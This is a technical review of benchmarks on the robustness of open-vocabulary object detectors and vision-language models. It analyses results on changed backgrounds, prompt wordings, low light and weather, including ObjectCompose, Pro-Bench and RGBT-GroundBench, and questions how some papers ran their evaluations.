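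A diffusion model paints by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each step, here in 20 steps. At every step it estimates the noise twice, once with the text prompt and once without, and combines the two estimates:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{no text}} + \lambda\,(\epsilon_{\text{text}} - \epsilon_{\text{no text}}).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the estimate with text. Malik and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 7.5, which pushes the picture much further towards the prompt.

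The prompt determines the kind of background. Using BLIP-2's caption as the prompt produces a new scene of roughly the same kind as the original. Other prompts specify textures or a vivid colour, as in "This is a picture of a vivid red background".

The adversarial version starts from the caption and searches for a background that confuses ResNet-50, an image classifier. ResNet-50 turns the original and the repainted photograph into feature vectors. The method then adjusts the half-finished picture and the numerical form of the prompt, over 30 repetitions, to push the two vectors as far apart as possible. The object stays fixed, so the whole shift comes from the background. The search doesn't use a detector, so these images are a worst case for ResNet-50 but only a hard case for the models below.

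For detection, ObjectCompose uses COCO-DC, which contains 1,127 photographs hand-picked from COCO's validation set and four repainted versions of each. The chosen photographs show objects that stand out clearly from the background. The test is paired, but the original photographs are easy because the selection favours large, distinct objects.

Malik and colleagues tested two older detectors with fixed classes on ObjectCompose. The average precision of Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also draws masks, fell from 58.0 on the original images to 48.1 on colour backgrounds, 45.8 on texture backgrounds and 37.1 on adversarial backgrounds. The detection transformer DETR fell from 65 to 52 on both colours and textures and to 42 on adversarial backgrounds. Despite their different designs, both kept about 64% of their original score in the hardest condition.

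The paper's conclusion that detectors cope better with new backgrounds than classifiers do is doubtful. The largest drop in classifier accuracy it reports, from 98% to 22%, comes from a different set of images than the detector results, and there the search for adversarial backgrounds directly targeted the class label. On the COCO-DC photographs, classifiers kept 67% of their accuracy under adversarial backgrounds, a slightly larger share than detectors kept.

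The caption backgrounds hardly affected the classifiers on COCO-DC, whose accuracy fell from 87.2% to 85.7%, but they lowered DETR's score from 65 to 53, almost as much as plain colours did. A likely reason is that the generator adds new objects. Given the caption "a man walking a dog", it may add a second dog. The classifier only has to name the largest labelled object, so a second dog does no harm. If a detector finds the second dog, however, the detection counts as a false positive because that dog is not in the annotations.

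Other results in the paper fit this explanation. With the object blanked out, CLIP could name its class from 24.6% of the caption backgrounds, compared with 20.1% of the real ones, so the repainting had added traces of the object. A segmenter's masks for the repainted photographs overlapped closely with the original masks (an IoU above 0.8) for 90% of the images with plain-colour backgrounds but only 70% of those with caption backgrounds. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the generator sometimes stretches small objects into the background.

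The ObjectCompose paper argues, however, that unwanted objects do not explain the losses. Adding the words "in the vivid colorful background" to the class descriptions raised the accuracy of a strong version of CLIP from 88.3% to 93.0% on colour backgrounds, close to its 95.8% on the originals. This is good evidence for colour backgrounds, where the prompt mentions no objects, but it leaves the question open for backgrounds generated from captions.

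### Three open-vocabulary detectors on COCO-DC

In 2024, Chhipa and colleagues ran their three detectors on the same images, again with prompts that listed only the classes present. The scores are mAP averaged over the ten IoU thresholds.

| Detector | Original | Caption | Colour | Texture | Adversarial | Retention, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL-ViT | 42.5 | 34.2 | 33.4 | 30.6 | 22.8 | 54% |
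| YOLO-World | 49.8 | 39.5 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 24.6 | 49% |
| Grounding DINO | 40.4 | 42.6 | 44.4 | 43.9 | 34.7 | 86% |

Although OWL-ViT and YOLO-World were trained on a wide range of images and texts, they lost about half their score on adversarial backgrounds, more than Mask R-CNN and DETR did.

YOLO-World lost 41% on plain colours, while OWL-ViT lost only 21%. Their designs gave reason to expect the opposite, since only OWL-ViT lets every image token draw on the whole picture. Among the ordinary classifiers in *ObjectCompose*, convolutional networks did hold up better than transformers, which the paper attributes to this same difference in design. With a colourful background, for example, ResNet-50 scored 88.2% and a small vision transformer 83.8%. Either the advantage of convolution disappears in detection, or the difference in training between YOLO-World and OWL-ViT outweighs it.

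### Why Grounding DINO's score rose

Grounding DINO scored 4 points higher on plain colours than on the untouched photographs. This may be because a plain backdrop removes the many things in a real photograph that resemble the objects in the prompt. Grounding DINO may be especially sensitive to these distractors, because it uses the words of the prompt to choose which parts of the image to consider. But it also gained 2 points on caption backgrounds, where the generator adds objects as well as removing them.

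Traces of the repainting could also help. The mask in ObjectCompose is slightly larger than the object, so a thin rim of the old background remains and visibly outlines the object against the new one. When Merlo and colleagues replaced an object with a newly painted one of the same category, models named the new object slightly better than the original, and the researchers suspected that subtle flaws in the painting made it stand out. But OWL-ViT and YOLO-World would have received images with the same kinds of traces, and their scores fell.

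There is also reason to doubt Grounding DINO's score of 40.4 on the original images. COCO-DC is easier than COCO, and OWL-ViT and YOLO-World score 16 and 10 points higher on it, but Grounding DINO scores 8 points lower than the 48.4 listed for it on COCO. Chhipa and colleagues did not measure the 48.4 themselves. If Grounding DINO's COCO score under their settings was about 26, as their corruption tests suggest, then 40.4 is a gain of 14 points, in line with the other two detectors. The same unfavourable setting probably lowered both scores.

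One such setting could even make a change of background raise the score. Suppose the experimenters discard every box with a confidence below 0.3. In a set of ten cups, the detector draws ten correct boxes, but four score below 0.3 and are discarded. Recall is then 60%, and average precision cannot exceed 0.6. If a plain backdrop makes the detector slightly more confident and two of those four boxes are kept, the limit rises to 0.8, although the detector locates the cups no better than before. Rerunning the test without a cut-off would show whether this happened.

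The most plausible explanation is that the scoring settings kept the first score low, and removing distractors from the images partly offset this. The rise is therefore weak evidence that Grounding DINO ignores background.

Comparing the adversarial images with the caption images is fairer than comparing them with the originals. Both sets have repainted backgrounds and start from the same captions. The main difference is that the adversarial images come from a search for a confusing background. Between the caption and adversarial images, YOLO-World loses 38%, OWL-ViT 33%, DETR 21% and Grounding DINO 19%. Grounding DINO is still the most robust of the three open-vocabulary detectors, but it is only about as robust as DETR, a much older model with a fixed list of classes.

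### Described objects in new landscapes

In March 2026 *Consistency Beyond Contrast* introduced a background test that uses longer descriptions than the class names in COCO-DC. It is built from the D³ dataset, in which a phrase can match several objects, one or none. The researchers tried inpainting but rejected it because it blurred the edges of people's hair and clothes and filled a picture of spectators in bleachers with extra people. They instead generated empty landscapes and skies separately, cut out the labelled objects with SAM and pasted them on top.

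Each of the 10,578 original photographs received three new backgrounds, and the test scores all four versions together. The small version of GLIP fell from an average precision of 19.1 on the originals to 16.8 on this mixed set, and FIBER, a similar detector, fell from 22.7 to 20.1. These losses of about 12% understate the effect of the new backgrounds, because a quarter of the images are unchanged. If the score were a simple average over images, the loss on the new backgrounds alone would be about 15%.

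Some of this loss may occur because the edit made some phrases false. D³ also contains descriptions of what is missing, such as "a dog without a leash". Both detectors lost only 5% on these, but 13% to 14% on descriptions of what is present. Pasting a dog into a meadow can easily remove a leash or sofa that a phrase mentions, but it rarely adds a leash.

Fine-tuning on pasted objects reduced GLIP's sensitivity to background changes but not FIBER's. GLIP then scored 30.0 on the originals and 29.6 on the mixed set. FIBER scored 37.6 and 33.1, the same proportional loss as before fine-tuning, although the paper describes the drops as small. The training backgrounds came from the same three families of prompts as the test backgrounds (seasons, skies and landscapes), so GLIP's stability may not extend to other settings, such as kitchens.

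### Multimodal language models and misleading context

Most tests of multimodal language models require an answer about the image, not a box. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) kept the photographs unchanged but varied the questions. For a picture of a baseball field, it replaced "Is there a baseball bat in the image?" with a question about a vehicle that was also present but did not fit the scene. Other questions were about things that fitted the scene but were absent. On 50 pairs of questions, the F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of four models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, fell from between 96 and 100 to around 60. Since half the answers were yes and half no, 60 is not far above guessing.

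Li and colleagues attribute the fall entirely to context because the images were identical, but the objects in the questions differed. In the full benchmark of 2,000 questions, the "yes" objects come from the smaller half of the objects in each photograph, and small objects are harder to see in any setting. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6 on this benchmark and GPT-5 scored 78.6. Two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro and OWLv2, scored 72.5 and 72.0, with any sufficiently confident box counting as "yes", so searching for a named object, as detectors do, evidently did not protect against errors.

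*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2025) scores locations, but it replaces the object and keeps the scene. When asked for the "item used for watering plants" after that object has been replaced, models often mark a plausible substitute such as a bottle. A kitchen robot with this fault would bring some other object when there was no cup. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) generates pictures of unlikely scenes, such as a small wooden boat in a bathroom. These pictures have no matching versions in ordinary settings, so a wrong answer could be due to the strange setting or to a badly drawn boat.

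The effect of added distractors is clearest in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (June 2026). Sun, Zhan and colleagues collected 800 questions with images from three existing benchmarks, mainly of mathematical and scientific reasoning. Experts added a distractor to 100 of the images by hand. Each distractor had to be plausible, factually correct and irrelevant to the question, so that the right answer stayed the same. GPT-5.5 then used these examples to write editing instructions for the other images, and an image generator carried them out. People checked every result and kept 506 pairs.

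| Model | Original images | With distractor | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0 | 73.7 | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning versions of it | 71.9 to 83.4 | 61.3 to 75.3 | 8.1 to 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.8 | 83.6 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.0 | 81.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.7 | 69.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 3.6 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. Every model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning lost more accuracy when backgrounds were replaced than the model it came from. Noise, blur and similar damage to the same 506 images produced no such pattern, so the reasoning models do not seem to have weaker visual perception. The difference for Qwen3-VL is small, with a net loss of about 20 answers for the reasoning version and 6 for the original, but it is in the same direction as the other five.

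GPT-5 mentioned the distractor in 53% of its wrong answers and 9% of its correct ones, which suggests that distractors caused errors by becoming part of the model's reasoning. But some of those questions may have been hard for other reasons, and a model may mention more of the objects in an image when a question is hard.

Sun and colleagues scored answers, not locations, and many of their images are charts or diagrams. A model could find the right object and still be marked wrong because it reasoned badly about it. The result is a reason to test whether step-by-step reasoning makes a model draw a box around the wrong cup in a crowded kitchen, but it does not show that this happens.

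## Sixteen detectors at real robot sites: Pro-Bench

COCO-O and COCO-DC use 80 everyday classes, and Chhipa and colleagues prompted their detectors with plain class names. Working robots encounter more unusual objects, which people around them describe in whole phrases. Pro-Bench, which Nwankwo and colleagues published in September 2026, tests detectors on such objects and phrases. It has more than 13,000 frames from robots in tunnels, industrial sites, buildings, woodland and streets, in which annotators marked about 74,500 objects by hand.

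The 515 queries range from category names to descriptions of an object's attributes, state, parts, position or use, such as "a tunnel exit door ahead of the sandy path" and "an object suitable for sensor calibration". Each query also appears in two other wordings, as a short category label and inside the template "a photo of ...". The frames and correct boxes stay the same across wordings, so Pro-Bench is a paired test of wording, but not of any visual change.

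Nwankwo and colleagues ran sixteen model configurations without further training. This table gives results for nine of them, with mAP as a fraction, so 0.696 means 69.6 on the scale used so far.

| Model | Short label, IoU 0.5 | Original query, IoU 0.5 | Template, IoU 0.5 | Original query, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3-Lite | 0.737 | 0.696 | 0.541 | 0.594 |
| OWLv2-L | 0.540 | 0.567 | 0.569 | 0.477 |
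| OmDet-T | 0.454 | 0.431 | 0.363 | 0.355 |
| SAM 3 | 0.440 | 0.417 | 0.044 | 0.375 |
| YOLOE-X | 0.188 | 0.274 | 0.264 | 0.242 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.257 | 0.238 | 0.234 | 0.201 |
| YOLO-World-X | 0.216 | 0.171 | 0.163 | 0.147 |
| LLMDet-L | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.005 |
| Grounding DINO-T | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.124 | 0.048 |

The 2024 comparison ranked Grounding DINO first, YOLO-World second and OWL-ViT third on drawings. Pro-Bench reverses that order, and Grounding DINO-T comes fifteenth of sixteen on the original queries. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because Pro-Bench gives scores only for the robot sites, with no ordinary scores for comparison, but such a large drop in rank still needs an explanation.

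### Why Grounding DINO did so badly

Model size explains little of the variation in scores. The large OWLv2 beats the base version by 0.060, and the largest YOLO-World beats the smallest by 0.031. In MM-Grounding-DINO, the open version of Grounding DINO, the large model scores lower than the small one (0.040 against 0.073).

The version of a model matters more. OWLv2-B scores 0.507, more than twice OWL-ViT's score. The two models share the same basic design, but OWL-ViT was trained on less varied data. The improvement is smaller on COCO, where Carion and colleagues list OWLv2 at 38.2, about 1.4 times the 26.4 that Chhipa and colleagues list for OWL-ViT. More varied training data may therefore help more at unusual sites than on ordinary photographs, although the two COCO figures come from different experiments and possibly different model sizes.

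Long queries do not cause Grounding DINO's low score either. It scores even lower with short labels (0.037), and the OWL models score far higher than it does in all three wordings.

Unfamiliar objects are a better explanation. LVIS is a dataset that labels COCO's photographs with about 1,200 categories instead of 80, so it changes the vocabulary while keeping the same kind of picture. In the tests of Carion and colleagues, Grounding DINO fell from 45.7 on COCO to 20.5 on LVIS, while OWLv2 fell only from 38.2 to 35.2. The order of the two reversed without any change of lighting, viewpoint or style. (LVIS also labels more small objects, which may account for some of the loss.)

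However, Grounding DINO does not fail on every unusual collection. On RF100-VL, a set of 100 specialised detection datasets, Carion and colleagues measured 15.7 for Grounding DINO and 15.2 for SAM 3, both without further training. On Pro-Bench, SAM 3 scores more than seven times as high as Grounding DINO. A difference that large is probably due in part to how the experimenters ran the models.

A confidence cut-off could have this effect. Grounding DINO scores each part of the image by its best match with any word in the prompt, so extra words can raise the scores and put more boxes above the cut-off. This would explain why adding "a photo of", which says nothing about the object, more than doubles Grounding DINO's mAP. Another configuration of Grounding DINO in the same test scores 0.152 on the original queries, almost three times the score of the configuration in the table.

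Boxes from LLMDet and MM-Grounding-DINO sometimes count as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but almost never at 0.75, where the three configurations score between 0.000 and 0.005. A sideways shift would have to be between 14% and 33% of the object's width to cause this. These detectors score above 50 on COCO averaged over ten IoU thresholds, which they could not do with boxes this loose. A mistake in converting coordinates after resizing the frames would produce this pattern. Grounding DINO-T does not show the pattern and keeps 87% of its score at 0.75.

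Vocabulary therefore probably explains part of the reversal, and the settings probably explain part of its size. Neither effect is evidence that Grounding DINO performs poorly because of how tunnels or woodland look.

### Two models with the same image encoder

The top of the ranking is just as hard to interpret. Pro-Bench uses the name SAM3-Lite for a model from *SAM3-LiteText* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). This model differs from SAM 3 only in its text encoder, which is smaller and was trained to reproduce the original encoder's output vectors, so both models process images with the same network.

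On SA-Co Gold, a benchmark of short noun phrases, the three sizes of this model score between 51.9 and 53.1, slightly below SAM 3's 54.1. On Pro-Bench, SAM3-Lite beats SAM 3 by 0.279. Better vision cannot be the reason, because the two models have the same image backbone. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy et al., 2026) found that open-vocabulary detectors with similar backbones are about equally robust to image noise, so if darkness or blur determined the scores, the two models should score about the same.

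One difference is that Zeng and colleagues trained the new encoder to give a prompt nearly the same vector regardless of word order, as with "white shirt man" and "man white shirt". This might help with awkward queries, but SAM3-Lite's lead is slightly larger with short labels (0.297), which have few words to rearrange.

The running times suggest another cause of the gap between SAM3-Lite and SAM 3. Nwankwo and colleagues measured 683 milliseconds per image for SAM3-Lite and 267 for SAM 3. SAM3-Lite has the same image encoder and a smaller text encoder, so it should not take more than twice as long. The two probably ran in different software or with different settings, which may account for some of the gap. Neither is fast enough for a robot that needs an answer for every frame of a 30-frame-per-second camera. OmDet-T, a detection transformer built for speed, takes 23 milliseconds and is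 the most accurate of the models that are fast enough.

### Finding the same object under every wording

Comparing wordings within one model is safer because the frames stay the same. Ten of the sixteen configurations did best with the short label and five with the template. Only YOLOE-X, a fast detector from the YOLO family, did best with the original query.

This seems odd at first, because a short label contains less information. If a frame shows two doors, "door" does not specify the one ahead of the sandy path. Either most targets are the only object of their kind in the frame, or the detectors make little use of the rest of the phrase. Some queries cannot be solved from a category name. None of the four models in Nwankwo and colleagues' examples found the "object suitable for sensor calibration", although the calibration target was in plain view.

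Average scores hide whether a model finds the same objects each time. Nwankwo and colleagues therefore report prompt-consistent recall (PCR), the share of targets that a model finds under all three wordings. If $R_w$ is the set of targets found with wording $w$ at an IoU of at least 0.5, and $N$ is the number of targets, then

$$\mathrm{PCR} = \frac{|R_{\text{label}} \cap R_{\text{original}} \cap R_{\text{template}}|}{N}.$$

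A second measure, localisation consistency (PLC), describes how little the boxes move for the targets that a model does find each time. With $R$ for the set of targets found under all three wordings and $b_i^w$ for the box around target $i$, one can write it as the average IoU between pairs of predicted boxes:

$$\mathrm{PLC} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \frac{1}{3}\sum_{w < w'} \mathrm{IoU}\big(b_i^{w},\, b_i^{w'}\big).$$

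Suppose a kitchen robot has to find ten objects. It finds eight from short labels, eight from the original queries and six from the template, but only four with all three wordings. PCR is 0.4, even though each wording finds at least six objects. If the three boxes around each of those four objects overlap pairwise with IoUs of 1, 0.9 and 0.9, PLC is 0.93. The six objects that the robot misses at least once don't affect PLC.

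| Model | mAP, original query | PCR | PLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3-Lite | 0.696 | 0.847 | 0.917 |
| OWLv2-L | 0.567 | 0.482 | 0.994 |
| OmDet-T | 0.431 | 0.243 | 0.958 |
| SAM 3 | 0.417 | 0.024 | 0.984 |
| YOLOE-X | 0.274 | 0.072 | 0.996 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.238 | 0.180 | 0.999 |

OmDet-T and SAM 3 have almost the same mAP, but OmDet-T finds ten times as many targets under all three wordings. YOLOE-X scores higher than OWL-ViT on the original queries but finds fewer than half as many targets under all three wordings. OWL-ViT might be the better choice of the two for a robot that takes instructions from several people.

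SAM3-Lite found at least 85% of the targets with every wording, but its mAP with the template was only 0.541. Much of its drop in mAP with the template therefore probably comes from wrong boxes with high scores rather than from missed objects.

OWL-ViT's localisation consistency of 0.999 is less impressive than it looks, because it follows almost directly from the model's design. OWL-ViT draws all its boxes before it compares them with the phrase, so a new wording can make it choose a different box but cannot move any of the boxes.

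### How a template defeats SAM 3

SAM 3 falls from 0.417 to 0.044, a loss of 89%, when the template adds "a photo of" to the query. Carion and colleagues report that the same model loses only about 1% when drawings, cartoons and tattoos replace photographs, scoring 56.4 on COCO and 55.7 on COCO-O. Those scores come from other images and a stricter metric, but the difference between the two losses is too large for that to matter much.

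SAM 3 scores nearly as well with the original queries as with short labels, so the length of the query is not the problem. When SAM 3 works with a multimodal language model, the language model turns complex requests into noun phrases and checks the masks SAM 3 returns. *SAM3-I* (2026) criticises this arrangement for losing detail about which object the user means, and trains an extended SAM 3 to take instructions directly.

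A more likely cause is the template's literal meaning. "A photo of a door" names a photo, and a tunnel contains a door but no photo. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 with many hard negatives, phrases that nearly fit an image but name something absent from it. In a shorter training run, the model's score for judging whether the named thing was present rose from 0.44 with no hard negatives to 0.68 with 30 per image, where 1 is perfect. The same training could lead SAM 3 to reject a phrase because of the word "photo".

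SAM 3 would then give a low presence estimate, and a confidence cut-off could remove every box in the image. Carion and colleagues count only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 in their own benchmark, and the example code for the smaller model on Hugging Face's *SAM3-LiteText* page uses the same threshold. A similar setting in Pro-Bench would explain most of the collapse. Running SAM 3 again without the cut-off would test this.

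The two consistency measures fit this account. SAM 3 finds only 2.4% of targets under all three wordings, but the boxes around those targets hardly move (0.984). The template seems to disturb the model's decision about whether the object is there, not its ability to outline it. However, the few targets found under all three wordings are probably the clearest ones, and their boxes would be stable anyway.

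SAM3-Lite loses only 22% under the same template. Its training to handle changes in word order may make it less sensitive to the extra words. That training may also make it worse at phrases whose meaning depends on word order, and Zeng and colleagues expect their model to do worse on linguistically complex prompts.

### Wording and visual conditions together

Pro-Bench has no matched set of ordinary images, so readers cannot calculate a drop or a retention figure from it. The published tables also give each model a single score across all sites, with no breakdown by light or viewpoint. Even a separate score for tunnels would not isolate the effect of darkness, because tunnel images also involve unusual objects, dust and a camera close to the ground. *ODOV Benchmark the Open Domain Open Vocabulary Object Detection* (2026) deliberately combines visual and vocabulary changes, with 46,949 images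 from 15 kinds of scene and 1,203 categories. A low score there also leaves unclear which change caused it.

Pro-Bench is also less varied than its number of frames suggests. Its 515 queries cover 74,500 marked objects, an average of about 145 each, and many of these are probably the same door or sign in successive frames. A model that misinterprets one query can miss every object it covers.

The damage from a change in wording can also depend on the visual conditions, and vice versa. Suppose SAM 3 gives the red cup an individual score of 0.9, and the evaluation discards boxes that score below 0.5. The presence estimates in this example are invented.

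| Condition | Presence estimate | Final score | Box kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright kitchen, short label | 0.95 | 0.86 | yes |
| Bright kitchen, template | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes |
| Dark kitchen, short label | 0.70 | 0.63 | yes |
| Dark kitchen, template | 0.50 | 0.45 | no |

The model misses the cup only when the scene is dark and the prompt uses the template. An experimenter who dimmed the lights and used only short labels would conclude that the model was robust to darkness, while one who used only the template would conclude that it was not. To test whether real detectors behave this way, researchers would have to run all the wordings on both ordinary and changed images of the same scenes. To measure the effect of light alone, they would have to keep the wording fixed.

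## Darkness and bad weather: RGBT-GroundBench

RGBT-GroundBench labels every scene by light and weather, whereas Pro-Bench gives no separate scores for dark scenes. RGBT-GroundBench also pairs each colour photograph with a thermal image, which records heat and needs no visible light, so it can test both how much darkness harms grounding and whether thermal images help.

### What darkness does to a photograph

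In a dark room, fewer photons reach the camera's sensor, so noise becomes large compared with the signal. *DarkQA* (Park, Ha and colleagues, 2025) models both the loss of light and the noise. Photons arrive at random, so the count at a pixel that receives $N$ photons on average varies by about $\sqrt{N}$ between exposures. That is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 8% with a sixty-fourth of the light. The camera's electronics add more noise, including faint bands along the rows and rounding errors.

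Photographers measure darkening in stops, each of which halves the light. Image files store brightness on a curved scale, so darkening by $s$ stops multiplies a stored pixel value by about $2^{-s/2.2}$. Suppose the red cup's pixels have red, green and blue values of (200, 40, 40). Six stops reduce them to about (30, 6, 6) and nine stops to (12, 2, 2). After nine stops, a blue cup that started at (40, 40, 200) is at (2, 2, 12). The two cups then differ by only 10 levels out of 255 in red and in blue. Noise of a few levels can hide much of that difference, so the word "red" is less help in finding the cup. The contrast at the cup's edge shrinks in the same way, so its outline is also harder to find.

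For DarkQA, Park and colleagues darkened images from 52 scanned homes in five steps and asked vision-language models the same questions at each step. They scored the models' answers but not bounding boxes. Every model became less accurate as the images got darker and noisier. Brightening the images with software before giving them to the model helped at some levels, but never restored accuracy to what it was in good light. Brightening amplifies the noise along with the signal and cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded.

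A thermal camera avoids the problem by recording the infrared radiation that objects give off, so a pedestrian or a running car can stand out at midnight. But a thermal image has no colours and little texture, so the word "red" doesn't help to find an object in it, even at noon. An empty cup at room temperature might also be almost invisible against the worktop, though a cup of hot tea would stand out clearly.

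### The images, phrases and labels

Zhao, Xi and colleagues published the dataset in December 2025 in *RGBT-Ground Benchmark*, which they revised in June 2026 and retitled *RGBT-GroundBench*. The dataset has 21,535 aligned pairs of colour and thermal images, with 38,760 marked objects. The images come from three older detection datasets and are divided by source into RefFLIR, RefM3FD and RefMFAD. Each image pair is labelled with one of 13 scene types, one of four light levels and one of four kinds of weather. Each object is labelled for occlusion and size, and counts as small if its box covers less than 1% of the image.

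The vision-language model Qwen-VL wrote the phrases and labeled the light, weather and occlusion, and people checked a sample. Objects in dark scenes are hard to make out, so Qwen-VL's phrases for them may be vague or wrong. The dataset also keeps only the largest object of each category in each image pair, so a model given a phrase about a car can often succeed by boxing the largest car and ignoring the rest of the phrase.

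The test set has 10,124 objects. The paper defines three subsets of it:

- testA contains normal-size objects in normal or strong light.
- testB contains objects of any size in weak or very weak light.
- testC contains small objects in any light.

A drop from testA to testB is not a measure of darkness alone, because testA leaves out all the small objects.

### Accuracy by light

The June revision covers 11 models. The December version gives detailed scores for ten: nine versions of six earlier grounding models, and RGBT-VGNet, a new baseline that takes both images. The researchers trained each model separately on each part of the dataset and shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a small object covers at most about 500 pixels, roughly a 22-by-22 square.

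Objects are spread very unevenly across the light labels. RefFLIR's test set, for example, has only about 8 objects in very weak light and 6 in normal light. The table therefore compares weak light with the most common brighter label in each part of the benchmark. The figures are Acc@0.5. HiVG-L and OneRef-L are the larger versions of two of the strongest earlier models.

| Part | Light | HiVG-L, colour | HiVG-L, thermal | HiVG-L, both | OneRef-L, colour | OneRef-L, thermal | OneRef-L, both | RGBT-VGNet, both |
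|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefFLIR | strong | 74.8 | 64.6 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 61.9 | 64.5 | 75.7 |
| | weak | 59.5 | 68.0 | 72.3 | 52.9 | 60.7 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| RefM3FD | normal | 65.6 | 61.2 | 70.0 | 62.4 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 71.7 |
| | weak | 69.2 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 69.5 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 81.5 |
| RefMFAD | normal | 66.5 | 61.6 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 67.2 | 70.0 |
| | weak | 60.3 | 57.1 | 60.8 | 59.5 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 64.2 |

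With colour images alone, all nine versions of the earlier models scored lower in weak light on two of the three parts, by 9 to 20 points on RefFLIR and 5 to 9 on RefMFAD. On RefM3FD, all seven versions with published scores did better in weak light, by 4 to 12 points. The RefM3FD results contradict Zhao and colleagues' own statement that every colour model loses accuracy sharply as the light fades.

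Training on dark images probably reduced the losses, since 42% of the dataset's image pairs are dark. (The paper's comparison with older benchmarks gives 23%, but that is the number of dark pairs divided by the number of objects.) Before HiVG-L was trained on RefFLIR, it had learned only from older grounding datasets with few dark scenes. At that stage it scored 49.5 in strong light and 32.9 in weak light, so it kept 66% of its strong-light score. After training on RefFLIR, it kept 79%.

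### Do dark scenes contain smaller objects?

Models find small objects much harder, so a difference in object size could look like an effect of light. The published subset sizes are enough to check this. Well-lit objects are those outside testB, and the normal-size ones among them make up testA, so the number of small, well-lit objects is

$$n_{\text{small, lit}} = n_{\text{test}} - n_{B} - n_{A}.$$

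For RefFLIR, the number of small, well-lit objects is 2,104 − 640 − 837 = 627. testC has 986 small objects, so the other 359 are in the dark. Small objects make up 56% of the dark group but only 43% of the well-lit group. Applying the same subtraction to the number of correct answers gives a separate accuracy for each combination of size and light. These are the results for HiVG-L with colour images, in per cent, and they are approximate because the paper's tables differ by a point or two.

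| Part | Small objects, lit / dark | Accuracy, all sizes, lit / dark | Accuracy, normal size, lit / dark | Accuracy, small, lit / dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefFLIR | 43 / 56 | 76 / 61 | 91 / 87 | 56 / 40 |
| RefM3FD | 54 / 36 | 67 / 70 | 94 / 91 | 43 / 34 |
| RefMFAD | 56 / 63 | 67 / 61 | 92 / 92 | 49 / 43 |

Overall accuracy on RefM3FD is higher in the dark because its dark scenes contain far fewer small objects. When normal-size and small objects are scored separately, HiVG-L was less accurate in the dark on both.

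To remove this effect, one can recalculate the dark scores as if each part's dark scenes had the same share of small objects as its well-lit scenes. HiVG-L's loss in the dark shrinks from 15 points to 9 on RefFLIR and from 6.5 to 3 on RefMFAD. On RefM3FD its gain of 3 points becomes a loss of 7. The correction also removes most of the apparent advantage for five other models on RefM3FD, turning gains of 6 to 12 points into anything from a loss of 3 to a gain of 3. (HiVG-B, the smaller version of HiVG, is not among the five because the paper gives two conflicting scores for it.)

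Thermal images provide another check because visible light does not affect them. If a model using only thermal images does worse on the dark scenes, something other than darkness must make those scenes harder. From brighter to weak light, HiVG-L's thermal score rose by 3 points on RefFLIR and 12 on RefM3FD, and fell by 4 on RefMFAD. Relative to these changes, its colour score fell by about 19, 8 and 2 points, respectively. These estimates are rougher because warm people and engines can stand out more against cold surroundings at night. Still, both methods suggest that darkness itself lowers scores, most on RefFLIR and least on RefMFAD.

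HiVG-L lost between 6 and 16 points on small objects in the dark, but no more than 4 on normal-size ones. This makes sense because noise partly cancels out over a large area. A nearby car still has a recognisable shape when its individual pixels are unreliable, while a distant pedestrian may cover too few pixels to form one.

### Accuracy by weather

Fog scatters light and washes out contrast, and rain adds streaks, reflections and blur. The table shows HiVG-L's Acc@0.5 in each kind of weather.

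| Part | Input | Fog | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefFLIR | colour | 59.1 | 68.4 | 59.3 | 74.8 |
| | thermal | 66.1 | 76.3 | 69.1 | 64.7 |
| | both | 70.0 | 73.7 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| RefM3FD | colour | 67.8 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 65.7 |
| | thermal | 81.1 | 72.9 | 63.7 | 57.0 |
| | both | 81.8 | 75.7 | 72.0 | 68.4 |
| RefMFAD | colour | 58.7 | 55.0 | 63.9 | 75.8 |
| | thermal | 58.6 | 53.1 | 58.2 | 72.5 |
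| | both | 60.8 | 55.9 | 63.8 | 73.8 |

These scores do not separate the effect of weather from that of darkness, because 84% of the foggy pairs and 90% of the rainy ones are also dark. Only 14 of the 5,357 sunny pairs are dark.

Thermal images helped most in RefM3FD's fog, where they beat colour by 13 points. In RefMFAD's fog they were no better than colour, and in its rain the thermal score was 19 points lower than in sun, almost as large a gap as for colour. Poor visibility in ordinary light cannot explain that gap. RefMFAD's rainy scenes may have smaller or more crowded objects, or rain may blur the thermal images too. (RefFLIR's high scores in rain mean little, since they rest on about 38 objects.)

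### LoRA and the value of a second image

The June revision reports that models adapted with LoRA are more robust in complex scenes. LoRA leaves a trained network's weights frozen and adds a small correction to them. If $W$ is a frozen weight matrix, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + \alpha AB,$$

where training changes only the two thin matrices $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With an inner width of 8, $A$ and $B$ together contain 12,288, or about 2% as many. The frozen weights keep what the network learned from its original, much larger set of images.

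In the December results, HiVG, which adapts CLIP with LoRA, scored higher than most other models both in the dark and in good light. It had at most a small advantage in how much accuracy it kept as the light weakened. With colour images on RefFLIR, the two versions of HiVG kept 72% and 79% of their strong-light accuracy in weak light, compared with 68% to 76% for the other seven models.

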